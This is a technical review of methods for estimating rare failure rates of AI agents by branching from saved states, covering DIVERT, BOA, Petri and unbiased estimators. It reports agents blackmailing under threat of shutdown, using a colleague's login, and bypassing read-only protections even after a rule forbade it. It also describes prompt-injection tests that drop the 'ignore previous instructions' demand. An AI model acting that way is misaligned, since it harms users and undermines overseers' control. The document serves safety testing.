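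DreamGuard uses a recurrent neural network instead of the expert's list of facts. The network updates a fixed-size summary of the run after each step. DreamGuard produces one score for whether the proposed action is itself hazardous and another for whether the run is heading towards a hazard. To train the second score, Lin and colleagues give the hazardous step a label of 1 and a step d steps earlier a label of exp(−(d − 1)/ρ), up to a set distance. All other steps, and all steps in safe runs, get 0. If ρ is 5, the label is 0.45 five steps before the hazard and 0.17 ten steps before.

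These labels measure how close a state is to a hazard, not how likely the hazard is. A state ten steps before a near-certain disaster gets 0.17, while a state one step before an unlikely disaster gets 1 if the disaster occurred in that run. Averaged over many runs, the score should still tend to rise with V(s), but it is biased towards late states, and its level depends on how many unsafe runs the training data contained. In tests, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of the unsafe long-horizon runs. It takes 25 milliseconds per call, so it could score the 60,000 states from a thousand episodes in 25 minutes.

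A well-behaved agent produces few unsafe runs to learn from, so *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato et al., 2018) learns failure predictors from weaker agents. This works to the extent that the weaker agents fail in the same situations as the agent under test. For example, if a small language model never obtains the credentials, its runs can't show which states involving credentials are dangerous for a larger model.

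### How well scores rank unfinished runs

For ordinary task success, the evidence is discouraging. *Probe-and-Resume* (Xu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that work at a computer terminal, with a critic model to choose among branches. At intermediate states, the critics ranked continuations only modestly better than chance, and giving them access to the machine helped little. Tree search using the critics did not significantly raise task success. Xu and colleagues explain that the agent's observations omit parts of the machine's state that the critic needs, and that partial progress is weak evidence of how a run will end. They therefore call the critic only when the agent believes it has finished.

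These tests measured capability, and only part of the result should carry over to harm. Hidden state is just as much a problem for safety testers, because a transcript may not show whether a key opens the live system or a test copy. But partial progress may be more informative about harm than about task success, at least where the failure needs a rare opportunity. Success at a long task depends on many later steps going right, whereas an agent can't delete live data if it never obtains production credentials. So a critic will probably be better at spotting opportunities for harm than at predicting whether the agent will take them.

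A critic's ranking of two states is also less reliable when the difference between them is small. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) compared a critic's ranking of possible next actions with the results of three continuations from each. The ranking was right 53% of the time in the half of cases where the critic's values were closest together, and 71% in the quarter where they were furthest apart. The critic correctly ranked 11 of the 12 pairs in which one action succeeded in all three continuations and the other in none. When harm is rare, the differences in value are small. If a credentials state has a V of 0.01 and an ordinary state has a V of 0, giving both the same score barely increases the training loss of a critic that predicts outcomes between 0 and 1.

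*Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* tested whether probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, can predict unsafe behaviour. The best probe of future behaviour had an AUROC of 0.801. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe's accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than that of always predicting the more common outcome, and probes trained on one domain and tested on another showed no gain in five of six pairings. The prompt's domain could be predicted from the activations almost perfectly, so a tester who used such a probe on a mixture of tasks might mostly learn which domain each task came from.

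Some critics do much better. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* reports one with an AUROC of 0.94 on recorded runs. When it was allowed to intervene in live runs, the effect ranged from none to a drop of 26 percentage points. The damage came from interrupting agents that would have succeeded. Branching from saved copies leaves the original run alone, so the AUROC on recorded runs is the more relevant figure.

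The next table shows what different AUROCs would mean if 2% of states were dangerous and the tester branched from every state that scored above 95% of the safe ones. It assumes that the scores of safe and dangerous states follow bell curves of equal width.

| AUROC | Share of dangerous states selected | Share of selected states that are dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 5% | 2% |
| 0.60 | 10% | 4% |
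| 0.80 | 32% | 12% |
| 0.94 | 71% | 22% |

Even a score with an AUROC of 0.60 roughly doubles the share of dangerous states among the branch points, which roughly halves the number of continuations needed to find each failure. But it also misses 90% of the dangerous states. Whatever score a tester uses, some continuations should start from randomly chosen states.

### Pilot continuations

A tester can also estimate V(s) by running a few continuations from each candidate state and counting the failures. This requires snapshots, a judge and compute, but no theory of what makes a state risky. It works well close to the failure. Ten continuations from the state with the finished script, where V is 0.4, have a 99% chance of including at least one deletion. From the credentials state, that chance is less than 10%, and the tester would need 299 continuations to raise it to 95%. For states like that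 one, the tester can instead count a more common event that tends to come before the failure, such as any command addressed to the live system.

Training methods that ration pilot runs have somewhat different aims. *FOCUS* gives more continuations to the states where they should most reduce the error in its value estimates. It also describes TRACE, a method that favours prefixes likely to lead to a mixture of successes and failures. A mixture is most likely when V is one half, so a tester who copied TRACE would skip the credentials states.

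Pilot continuations can also reveal which step changed the outcome. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, defined a measure of this, called counterfactual importance, for the sentences in a model's written reasoning. It takes three steps:

1. Run 100 continuations from just before the sentence, so that the model writes something in its place, and 100 from just after it.
2. From the runs with a new sentence, keep only those where it differs in meaning from the original. The test compares embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning, and requires a similarity below the median for all pairs of sentences in the data.
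3. Compare the distribution of final answers in the runs that are left with the distribution in the runs that kept the original sentence.

Without the second step, a sentence that the model almost always writes in some form would appear to have no effect, because its replacements would have the same meaning.

Bogdan and colleagues measure the difference between the distributions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the only outcomes are failure and safety, and the chance of failure is a with a different step and b with the original one, the divergence is

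D = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

Suppose the coding agent never deletes anything without the script, so that a = 0 and D = −ln(1 − b). Writing the script, with b = 0.4, then has an importance of 0.51. Obtaining the credentials, with b = 0.01, has an importance of only 0.01, although no deletion can happen without them. The measure is high for steps that nearly settle the outcome and low for steps that merely make it possible.

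The experiments used ten mathematics problems that a reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt scored highest for importance, above those that recalled facts or carried out calculations. Calculations had scored highest under an older technique, which interrupts the model and forces it to answer at once. The forced answer improves only when the calculation is done, even if an earlier plan made that calculation inevitable. For a tester, this suggests branching before the agent forms a plan, not just before it runs the command that carries out the plan.

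Bogdan and colleagues stop analysing a trace once more than 98% of continuations agree on the answer. This shortcut would be a mistake when studying rare failures. In the credentials state, 99% of continuations end safely, so the analysis would stop even though 1% do not.

### Steps that come back

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studies a blackmail scenario in which a model whose survival is under threat can threaten to reveal a man's affair. For each of four reasoning models, Macar and colleagues took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and ran 100 continuations from each sentence. Another model sorted the endings into six categories, from explicit blackmail to acceptance.

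Counterfactual importance was about the same for every type of sentence, partly because a model often repeats an idea later in its reasoning after the tester has removed it. Macar and colleagues therefore counted how many times they had to resample before an idea stayed away, which they call its resilience. They then recalculated importance using only continuations where the idea never returned. Statements about self-preservation took one to four attempts to remove, and removing them hardly changed the outcome, with a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003. Statements of a plan to blackmail had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues conclude that the models blackmail because they notice that they have leverage and form a plan, and that their talk of survival is mostly rationalisation.

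The self-preservation result is more convincing than the planning result. A continuation that ends peacefully is unlikely to contain a plan for blackmail, so keeping only the continuations without such a plan also tends to select the peaceful ones. This selection could account for some of the apparent effect of planning. Self-preservation statements had almost no effect even though the same selection applied to them.

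If a plan keeps reappearing when a tester resamples it, its cause lies earlier in the trajectory, and so does the useful branch point. In a trajectory of 60 calls that is known to end in failure, the tester can find that point by binary search. The tester first runs 20 continuations from call 30 to see whether failure is already common there. If it is, the tester tries call 15 next, and otherwise call 45. After about six rounds, or 120 continuations, the tester has located a step where the failure rate rises sharply. Twenty continuations per step are enough to detect a rise from 1% to 40%, but too few to detect an earlier rise from 0.02% to 1%.

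### Fixing the rule in advance

Before the main test, the tester should write the rule down precisely enough for two people to pick the same states. This is difficult. In the survey for *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, two people classified papers with a rubric fixed in advance and still disagreed about some of them. Only one of the two people had written down beforehand how to treat a run that starts under an altered condition and is scored only at the end.

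For the coding agent, a rule might read: "Branch at the end of the first turn in which the agent gains a working production credential, and run 100 continuations. In one episode in twenty, chosen at random before the episode begins, also branch at a random call." The tester would also have to specify what counts as a working credential, what happens if the snapshot fails, and, if a model makes the decision, its version, prompt and threshold. The rule uses only information available at the time of the branch, so a program can apply it before the episode's outcome is known.

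The tester next tries the rule on a few hundred pilot episodes. If it never fires, or fires in every episode, the threshold needs to change. If the selected states lead to commands against the live system no more often than randomly chosen states do, the rule needs a different trigger. The tester can revise the rule freely during the pilot, but then has to freeze it and collect new episodes for the main test. The pilot episodes can't count towards the failure rate, because the tester chose the rule after seeing how they ended.

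*Lost in Recovery* (2026) froze its choices in this way to study how much computer-use agents gain from returning to an earlier step after a failure. The researchers marked the restart steps in failed runs and wrote them into a fixed run plan. They replayed the saved actions up to each step and let the agent continue from there. Every comparison therefore used the same failed runs and restart steps. A tester who wants a failure rate would also need to fix the choice of episodes in advance, because a plan drawn up only from failed runs has already selected for the outcome being measured.

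## Branching to find failures

A tester who only wants examples of failure can ignore most of these precautions, and can even change what happens after the branch. For example, DIVERT, a 2026 system from IBM Research, rewrites what a simulated user says to the agent. BOA, a system from Northeastern University from the same year, keeps the user's request fixed and searches through the outputs the model could produce.

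### Changing the user's reply

Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026), in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, tested DIVERT on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop or a telecoms company. Each task gives the customer a goal, and a program checks at the end whether the agent handled it correctly. DIVERT has six steps:

1. Run a few full rollouts of each task and save a snapshot, including the simulated user's state and the random seed, before every user message.
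2. Pick one of the trajectories. DIVERT takes them in rotation, so failed runs get no more branches than successful ones.
3. Show the whole trajectory to a language model and ask which user message, if changed, would alter the agent's behaviour most without changing what the user wants.
4. Have a language model write three alternatives to that message. The prompt asks for replies that challenge the agent in a new way.
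5. Compare the embeddings of the three replies with that of the original, and keep the least similar reply.
6. Restore the snapshot from just before the message, insert the new reply, and let the conversation run to its end.

The new trajectory joins the pool, so later branches can start from it.

In one airline task, the customer wanted to cancel a reservation but had no verifiable proof of insurance. In the original run, the agent followed the policy and escalated the case without cancelling. DIVERT then replaced the customer's message with one that gave an insurance confirmation number, as a real customer could easily do. This time the agent cancelled the reservation, although the airline's records showed no insurance.

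The next table gives results for the 50 airline tasks, with OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B as both agent and customer.

| Runs per task | Agent tokens in total | Tasks with at least one failure | Failures per 100,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 full rollouts | 1.1 million | 40 | 15.2 |
| 2 full rollouts, 4 branches | 1.0 million | 43 | 18.2 |
| 8 full rollouts | 1.5 million | 41 | 14.7 |
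| 2 full rollouts, 8 branches | 1.4 million | 44 | 19.7 |

Replacing four of six full rollouts with branches raised failures per token by 20%. Much of this gain comes from shorter runs. A branch uses about 80% as many agent tokens as a full rollout, so the replacement would have raised failures per token by about 15% even if branches failed no more often.

Nakash and colleagues removed parts of DIVERT to find out where its wider coverage comes from. With twelve full rollouts per task, they found failures in an average of 78 tasks per domain. When they replaced four of the rollouts with branches from the points DIVERT had chosen, but let the simulated user continue as usual, the average fell to 75, probably because the branches repeated the openings of runs that the tester already had. Rewriting the user's replies raised the average to 80, and choosing the least similar reply raised it to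 81. The extra failing tasks therefore came from the new replies.

For the same reason, a tester shouldn't run too few full rollouts. Nakash and colleagues compared three approaches in the retail and telecom domains, which have 114 tasks each. With ten full rollouts per task, they found failures in 90 retail tasks and 96 telecom tasks. With five rollouts and five branches, they found failures in 98 and 101, but with one rollout and ten branches, they found them in only 88 and 90.

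The token counts and failure rates imply that more than half of the airline runs failed, both with and without branching. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well DIVERT would find failures as rare as the coding agent's one-in-5,000 deletion.

Some of the failures may also be caused by the simulated customer. A language model judged that 25% of the rewritten airline messages did not pursue the task's purpose, compared with 28% of the originals. If a customer asks for the wrong thing and gets it, the final check may count the result as the agent's failure. The benchmark can also be wrong. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* that later audits found faulty tasks and rewards in the version of τ-bench they used.

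Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play the customers and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The models were too cooperative, gave too much information at once and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. This is a good reason to make simulated customers more difficult, though that won't necessarily make them more realistic. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), another comparison with real people on τ-bench, found that simulated users brought out different failures than real people did. A tester who relies on simulated users may find failures that real customers would seldom cause and miss some that real customers would cause.

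Petri, an open-source auditing tool, also branches by changing the user's words, but a model chooses what to try next during the test. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* describes an auditor model that plays the user, invents the tools' results and can return the target model to an earlier point. Only the auditor retains a memory of the abandoned branch. In one scenario, the user is in a manic episode and wants to empty their savings and drive to Nevada that night. If the target urges caution, the auditor can roll back, leave out the savings and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip.

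The auditor learns from each attempt, so its branches aren't independent samples. Someone also has to decide which branch represents the audit. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) removed the rollback tool from Petri mainly to avoid choosing which branch to score for realism.

### Searching the model's own outputs

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, so its possible outputs form a tree. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) argues that testers should search this tree for unsafe behaviour, because a few sampled runs will mostly follow its most likely paths.

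Within each turn, BOA builds a tree of text chunks, which were four tokens long in the experiments, and tries up to ten different chunks after each one. It uses a priority queue to choose which chunk to extend next. To score a chunk, BOA samples five short continuations from it and has a judge model rate their safety. Early in a turn, BOA prioritises breadth to cover a variety of openings. Later it prioritises the chunks that seem most likely to lead to something unsafe. BOA uses chunks because judging after every token would use up the time limit before the agent finished a single tool call.

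A second tree connects the turns. When a turn ends in a tool call, BOA runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and starts a new chunk tree from there. BOA explores the tree of turns level by level, without giving priority to unsafe branches. If a tool call is malformed, BOA marks that path as safe without running the judge, since the call can't do anything.

BOA also drops branches that are too unlikely. A fixed minimum probability wouldn't work, because a text becomes less probable with every token. Even if each token has a 90% chance, a particular 200-token output has a probability of only about one in 1.4 billion. BOA therefore sets the cutoff for a trajectory of n tokens at

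τ(n) = ε × L(n),

where L(n) is the average probability of the first n tokens in trajectories sampled from the agent, and ε is a small number chosen by the tester. An older method, Adaptive Stress Testing, also takes likelihood into account, but uses it to look for the most likely failure, as *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* describes.

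BOA's cutoff can exclude ordinary behaviour, because the most likely texts dominate the average. Suppose an agent opens with one stock sentence 10% of the time, and otherwise writes one of many openings of the same length, each with a probability of one in a billion. L(n) is then about 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. If ε is 1 in 10,000, the cutoff is one in a million, so BOA keeps only the stock sentence and drops the openings the agent uses the other 90% of the time.

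### Two versions of BOA's safety score

Lin and colleagues define the safety score for a prompt as

S = (total probability of safe trajectories above the cutoff) / (total probability of all trajectories above the cutoff).

In their experiments, however, they describe the score as the fraction of explored trajectories that the judge labels safe. The two can be very different. Suppose BOA explores 100 trajectories, of which 40 are safe and have a total probability of 0.6, while 60 are unsafe and have a total probability of 0.001. The score as defined is 0.6/0.601, or 0.998, but the fraction of safe trajectories is only 0.40.

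The main experiment tested four open-weight models on 72 prompts from Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of risky tasks for agents. To choose the prompts, Lin and colleagues ran each model once per prompt with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. They selected some prompts that all four models had handled safely, some that none had, and some with mixed results. They say they took six prompts from each of eight risk categories, which would make 48, not 72, so some part of this description must be wrong.

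Qwen2.5 32B and Llama-3.1 70B had the highest average scores, at 0.53 and 0.52. On the prompts that all the models had handled safely with greedy decoding, Llama-3.1 70B scored 0.88, so BOA found unsafe trajectories that the greedy runs had missed. On the mixed prompts, Qwen2.5 32B scored 0.55 and Llama-3.1 8B only 0.18.

Lin and colleagues also tried BOA on seven cases of prompt injection, in which a tool's output contains malicious instructions. As defences, they compared a specific instruction not to trust such text with a more general safety reminder. They also tested a version of the attack without its opening demand that the agent ignore all previous instructions.

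| Average safety score | No defence | Specific instruction | General reminder | No defence, attack without opening demand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.396 | 0.825 | 0.327 | 0.176 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.423 | 0.925 | 0.909 | 0.086 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.803 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.639 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.812 | 0.939 | 0.876 | 0.679 |

On all four models, the attack worked better without the demand, perhaps because safety training had taught them to refuse text that contains it. With only seven cases, the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance. But the specific instruction helped every model, and helped the two weakest a lot.

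In the main experiment, a search took between two and six minutes per prompt on average, on Nvidia H100 processors. Token use varied far more, from 1,100 per prompt for Llama-3.1 70B to 92,900 for Llama-3.1 8B, which kept making invalid tool calls and trying again. Scoring a single chunk can take 500 tokens, so if the totals include this, BOA scored only about two chunks per prompt for the 70B model, which is too few for much of a search. The comparison between the two Llama models is also doubtful, because the search on the smaller one used more than eighty times as many tokens. Lin and colleagues point out that invalid calls count as safe, which should help the smaller model's score, but a longer search also has more chances to follow unsafe branches.

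They also compared BOA only with one greedy run per prompt, which is the more important gap. By their estimate, BOA typically uses as many tokens as 10 to 20 ordinary samples, and those samples would also reveal some failures that a greedy run misses. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025) compared an earlier version of BOA, for single replies to harmful requests, with sampling that used the same number of tokens. The search found unsafe replies from Llama-3.1 8B for 24.2% of prompts, and sampling found them for 11.7%. For the 70B model, the figures were much closer, at 13.3% and 10.9%.

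### Why neither output is a deployment rate

DIVERT changes the customer's replies but not the agent. To estimate from its results how often the agent would fail with real customers, a tester would need to know how often those customers send the replies that DIVERT inserts. Nobody knows this, and DIVERT picks the reply least like the original. It also chooses the branch point after examining the whole conversation. The proportion of its runs that fail therefore depends as much on how DIVERT chooses replies and branch points as on the agent.

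Whether an agent oversteps can depend more on the situation than on the model. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real coding sessions, had a model choose a point in each, and had an auditor model write the next few user messages and tool results from there. The auditor steered each session towards one of three situations, and a judge checked whether the agent overstepped. The ranges cover three recent models.

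| Situation | Behaviour the judge looked for | Sessions in which it occurred, out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's login fails and a colleague's is in a nearby file | Uses the colleague's login | 1–6 |
| The user only asks questions | Changes files anyway | 6–31 |
| A file the agent needs to edit is read-only | Gets around the protection | 87–94 |

A tester could report almost any failure rate by choosing among these situations. How often the agents overstep in ordinary use also depends on how often each situation arises, so none of these figures measures it.

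BOA leaves the user's request and the model's probabilities unchanged, but it selects which outputs to examine. The fraction it reports gives a one-in-a-billion trajectory the same weight as a common one, and includes too many unsafe trajectories because the queue prioritises them. Calculating the score as defined would correct the weights of the trajectories BOA found, but would still leave out everything below the cutoff, which may be most of the agent's behaviour, as in the example of the stock sentence.

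A tester can add up the probabilities of the different complete unsafe trajectories BOA finds to get a lower bound on the failure probability for the prompt, because no two of them can happen in the same run. This assumes that the judge is right and that the tools would return the same results again. But long trajectories have such tiny probabilities that the bound will usually be far too low to be useful. An unbiased estimate requires a branching rule fixed in advance and a weight for every continuation.

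### What a found failure establishes

A single genuine failure disproves the claim that an agent never does something. A failure found by DIVERT shows that the agent took the wrong action in a known state after a known user reply. The agent can produce the failures BOA finds in response to the original prompt, with its normal sampling settings and without an unusual reply from the user. Anthropic likewise considers individual cases of concerning behaviour in Petri audits informative regardless of the summary scores, and worth investigating further.

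Finding nothing is much weaker evidence. BOA may run out of time, and even a finished search is incomplete because it tries at most ten chunks at each point. If the model has two plausible tokens at each of four steps, there are already 16 possible chunks.

Before trying to fix a failure, a developer should read the transcript. A search for behavior the judge marks as unsafe will also find cases marked that way because the judge made a mistake or its instructions are odd. A person who rechecked ten of Lim and Neo's question-only sessions disagreed with the judge about three. In each of the three, the agent had changed only comments or documentation, which counted as overstepping under the written rule but not in the person's view. The developer should also check whether a real user could have sent the message before the failure, and whether the real tools would have returned the same results.

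The developer then restores the state just before the agent's mistake and reruns the agent from there, perhaps 20 times. The mistake may not recur every time. If 15 of the 20 continuations fail, the developer has a good test for any fix, since 20 safe continuations afterwards would be very unlikely without a real improvement. If only one fails, the test is poor, because with a true failure rate of 5%, all 20 continuations would be safe 36% of the time even if the fix did nothing.

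The cause of a mistake may come well before it. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) ran continuations from successive points in 47 failed attempts to fix software bugs, and located the step that decided each outcome. The median such step came 28% of the way through the attempt, so a developer who reads only the last few steps could easily miss the cause. These were ordinary task failures, though, and an agent that does harm may decide to do so later.

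Developers can also use known branch points to test an explanation. Lim and Neo suspected that agents bypassed the read-only protection because they mistook it for a fault. They went back to the same 100 points and added a project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra stopped bypassing the protection entirely. Moonshot's Kimi K3 still bypassed it in 13 sessions. In one session, it described the rule as a hard constraint and then tried several ways around it.

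## Estimating a failure rate from one round of branching

A search for failures doesn't produce a failure rate, but a single round of branching can, provided that the tester fixes the branching rule before the test begins. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run N full episodes, and save a snapshot the first time each one meets the rule.
2. Run R continuations from each snapshot.
3. Give every episode a score, Y. If the episode met the rule, Y is the share of its R continuations that ended in failure. If it never met the rule, or failed before it could, Y is simply 1 for a failure and 0 for a safe ending.
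4. Add up the scores and divide by N.

As a formula, the estimate of P is

P̂ = (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N) / N.

The tester divides by all N episodes, including the many that never branched. Dividing by the number that did branch would estimate the average V of a branch state, which for the imaginary coding agent is 1% rather than 0.02%.

The original episode also continues past its snapshot, and its ending is one more sample from the same state. The tester can ignore that ending or include it as an extra continuation and average over R + 1 runs. Adding it as a separate failure would count the episode twice.

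### Why the estimate is unbiased

An estimate is unbiased if its average over many repetitions of the whole test equals P. To prove that P̂ is unbiased, let S be the state in which an episode first meets the rule, or its final state if it never does. In a final state, V is 0 or 1.

Suppose that S is some particular state s. Each continuation from s fails with probability V(s), so the expected share of failures among them is V(s). Hence E[Y | S] = V(S). An ordinary episode that reaches s also has a probability V(s) of ending in failure, because the rule looks only at what has already happened and so reveals nothing more about the ending. Averaging V over the states therefore gives P, as it did when S was the state at a fixed step. Putting the two together,

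E[Y] = E[ E[Y | S] ] = E[V(S)] = P,

and the mean of N such scores has the same expectation.

The proof doesn't depend on the size of R or the quality of the rule. Branching at useless points makes the estimate imprecise but not biased. However, the proof fails if the tester picks branch points after seeing how episodes ended.

*Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues, 1996) applies the same conditioning argument one stage at a time to simulations that branch at several levels. The general version is harder to get right. *Unbiased Simulation of Rare Events in Continuous Time* (Hodgson, Johansen and Pollock, 2021) reports that a 2011 paper by Amrein and Künsch repaired a flaw in the original argument.

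Weights lead to the same estimator. Each of the N episodes starts with a weight of 1. When an episode reaches a branch state, the tester replaces it with R copies, each with a weight of 1/R, so the total weight stays at N. The estimate is the total weight of the failed runs divided by N. With 50 copies, each copy fails with probability V(s) and contributes 1/50 if it does. Together they contribute V(s) on average, the same as the original episode would have alone. *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019) illustrates this with coin tosses. The rare event is three heads, and each occurrence in a copied run counts as 1/7 instead of 1.

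### The credentials example

Suppose the tester runs 1,000 full episodes of the coding agent and branches whenever the agent obtains production credentials. This happens in about 20 episodes. The tester runs 50 continuations from each of the 20 states, or 1,000 in all. If the agent tends to finish soon after it gets the credentials, a continuation might average 12 tool calls, a fifth of a 60-call episode. The continuations then use as many tool calls as 200 full episodes, which brings the whole test to the equivalent of 1,200 episodes.

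With V = 0.01, about ten continuations end in a deletion. Each has a weight of 1/50, so their total weight is 0.2, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.0002, the true value of P.

The precision of this estimate depends on two kinds of chance: which states the episodes happen to reach, and how the continuations from those states happen to end. The law of total variance separates them:

Var(P̂) = (A + W/R) / N, where A = Var(V(S)) and W = E[V(S)(1 − V(S))].

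A is the variance between states, and W is the average variance within a state, which comes from the randomness of the continuations. A and W add up to P(1 − P), so the formula gives the variance of plain Monte Carlo when R = 1. Raising R shrinks only the W term.

When every credentials state has V = 0.01, A is 49 times P² and W is 4,950 times P². The relative standard error, meaning the standard error divided by P, is

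√((49 + 4,950/50) / 1,000) = √0.148 ≈ 0.38.

With 1,200 full rollouts, which use the same compute, it would be about 2.0. The tester would need about 34,000 full rollouts to match 0.38, which is 28 times the compute of the branched test.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses the same decomposition for benchmarks on which a model answers each question several times. Repetition helps much less there than in the credentials example, where 99% of the plain Monte Carlo variance comes from how the continuations end. If the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

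### When branch states differ in risk

That calculation assumed that all credentials states are equally dangerous. Suppose instead that a tenth of them have V = 0.1 and the rest have V = 0, perhaps because only some of the credentials allow deletion. P is still 0.0002, and the tester still expects 20 branch states and ten deletions, but all the deletions now come from about two of those states.

| V at the branch states | A/P² | W/P² | Relative standard error with R = 50 | Lowest possible, however large R is |
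| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 at all of them | 49 | 4,950 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 at a tenth, 0 at the rest | 499 | 4,500 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

More continuations can't bring the error below 0.71, because they add no information about how often the dangerous kind of state arises. A thousand episodes have a 13.5% chance of containing no such state, in which case the estimate is zero whatever R is. The test is still worth running, since matching an error of 0.77 would take about 8,500 full rollouts.

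Other kinds of evaluation have the same limit. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) proves that adding tasks to a benchmark can't remove the uncertainty from using few benchmarks or few scaffolds (the programs that run the model as an agent). Adding samples of one kind reduces only the variance terms associated with that kind.

*Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (Lagnoux and Lezaud, 2018) proves that splitting works best when all the states at a branch point have the same chance of leading to the rare event. In one of its examples, half of all runs reach the branch point in a state with a 0.1% chance of leading to the event, and 1% reach it in a state with a 10% chance. The more dangerous state supplies two thirds of the total probability, but nearly all the continuations start from the safer one. A tester whose branch point mixes such different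 states should narrow the branching rule, for instance by branching only when the credentials allow deletion.

A poor rule can waste continuations, but for a given N it can't make the estimate less precise than N plain rollouts, since A + W/R is never more than A + W. Methods that also discard runs lack this guarantee. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, repeatedly sort a language model's half-written texts into groups, then copy some and drop others to keep the total constant. Their estimate is unbiased however they form the groups, but its precision depends on the grouping. On one prompt, where about one story in 80,000 was toxic, their best grouping needed less than half as many samples as plain Monte Carlo for the same precision, while a random grouping needed more than five times as many as plain Monte Carlo.

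### Why continuations from one state are not independent

Given the state, the continuations from it are independent, because each uses fresh randomness. But the tester doesn't know V(s) and learns about it from each ending. In the unequal example, a continuation from a randomly chosen credentials state has a 1% chance of failing. If it fails, the state must be one of the dangerous ones, so the next continuation from that state has a 10% chance of failing. Failures therefore come in groups, and ten failures from two states are weaker evidence about P than ten failures from ten separate episodes.

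Glasserman and colleagues calculate the effect by letting all the copies from a branch state share one randomly drawn probability of success. The variance of the number of failures from one branch state is then

R v(1 − v) + R(R − 1) Var(V),

where v is the average of V over branch states and Var(V) is its variance over the same states. The first term is the ordinary variance of R independent trials. The other term adds the covariance for every ordered pair of continuations, and there are R(R − 1) such pairs. In the unequal example with R = 50, the terms are 0.495 and 2.205, so the shared prefix makes the variance 5.45 times as large.

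Medical researchers face the same problem in trials that enroll whole schools or villages. They call this factor the design effect and write it as 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people measured in each group and ρ, the intracluster correlation, is the share of the total variance that lies between groups. In the unequal example, ρ is 0.0009/0.0099, or about 0.09. Dividing the number of continuations by the design effect gives the effective sample size for estimating v, so 1,000 continuations from 20 states estimate v about as precisely as 183 independent ones. Even an unlimited number from those 20 states would be equivalent to only 220. *Optimal design of cluster randomized trials allowing unequal allocation of clusters* (Copas and Hooper, 2021) likewise shows that a trial with too few groups can't reach the desired statistical power, however many people it measures in each.

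The correlation between runs from one starting point can be far higher than 0.09. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of a small coding agent on each of 128 tasks. The agent failed 83 tasks every time, solved ten every time, and had mixed results on the other 35. The variance within tasks was 34% of the variance expected if all the runs were independent with the same chance of success, which implies a ρ of about 0.66. With four runs per task, as in each of the study's two sessions, the design effect is about 3, so 512 runs estimate the overall failure rate on tasks of this kind about as precisely as 172 runs on separate tasks would. These runs shared only a task, whereas continuations also share everything the agent did before the branch.

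### Confidence intervals by original episode

The safest way to allow for this dependence is to treat each original episode, with all its continuations, as one observation. The N scores are independent of each other even though the continuations behind a score are not. The standard error is then

SE = √( Σ(Yᵢ − P̂)² / (N(N − 1)) ).

The tester doesn't need to know A, W or ρ to use this formula, because the spread of the scores already reflects them.

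Suppose that 18 of the 20 credentials states produce no deletions and the other two produce four and six. The non-zero scores are then 0.08 and 0.12, and the other 998 are zero. P̂ is 0.0002 with a standard error of 0.00014, or 72% of the estimate. If the tester treated the 1,000 continuations as independent, the relative standard error from ten failures would appear to be only 31%. Miller found a similar discrepancy on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The standard error for Anthropic's models was 1.34 points when calculated by passage and 0.44 by question.

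The usual 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from −0.00008 to 0.00048. Its lower end is impossible because a probability can't be negative, and the whole interval is unreliable because only two of the thousand scores are above zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such intervals when there are fewer than a few hundred data points, and the relevant number here is closer to 20 than to 1,000.

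One alternative is the bootstrap. The tester draws 1,000 episodes at random from the original 1,000, with replacement, and keeps each episode's continuations together. Repeating this many times and taking the middle 95% of the resulting estimates gives an interval from 0 to about 0.0005. That range is at least possible, but the bootstrap only resamples states the tester has seen, so it can't account for a more dangerous kind of state that happened not to arise.

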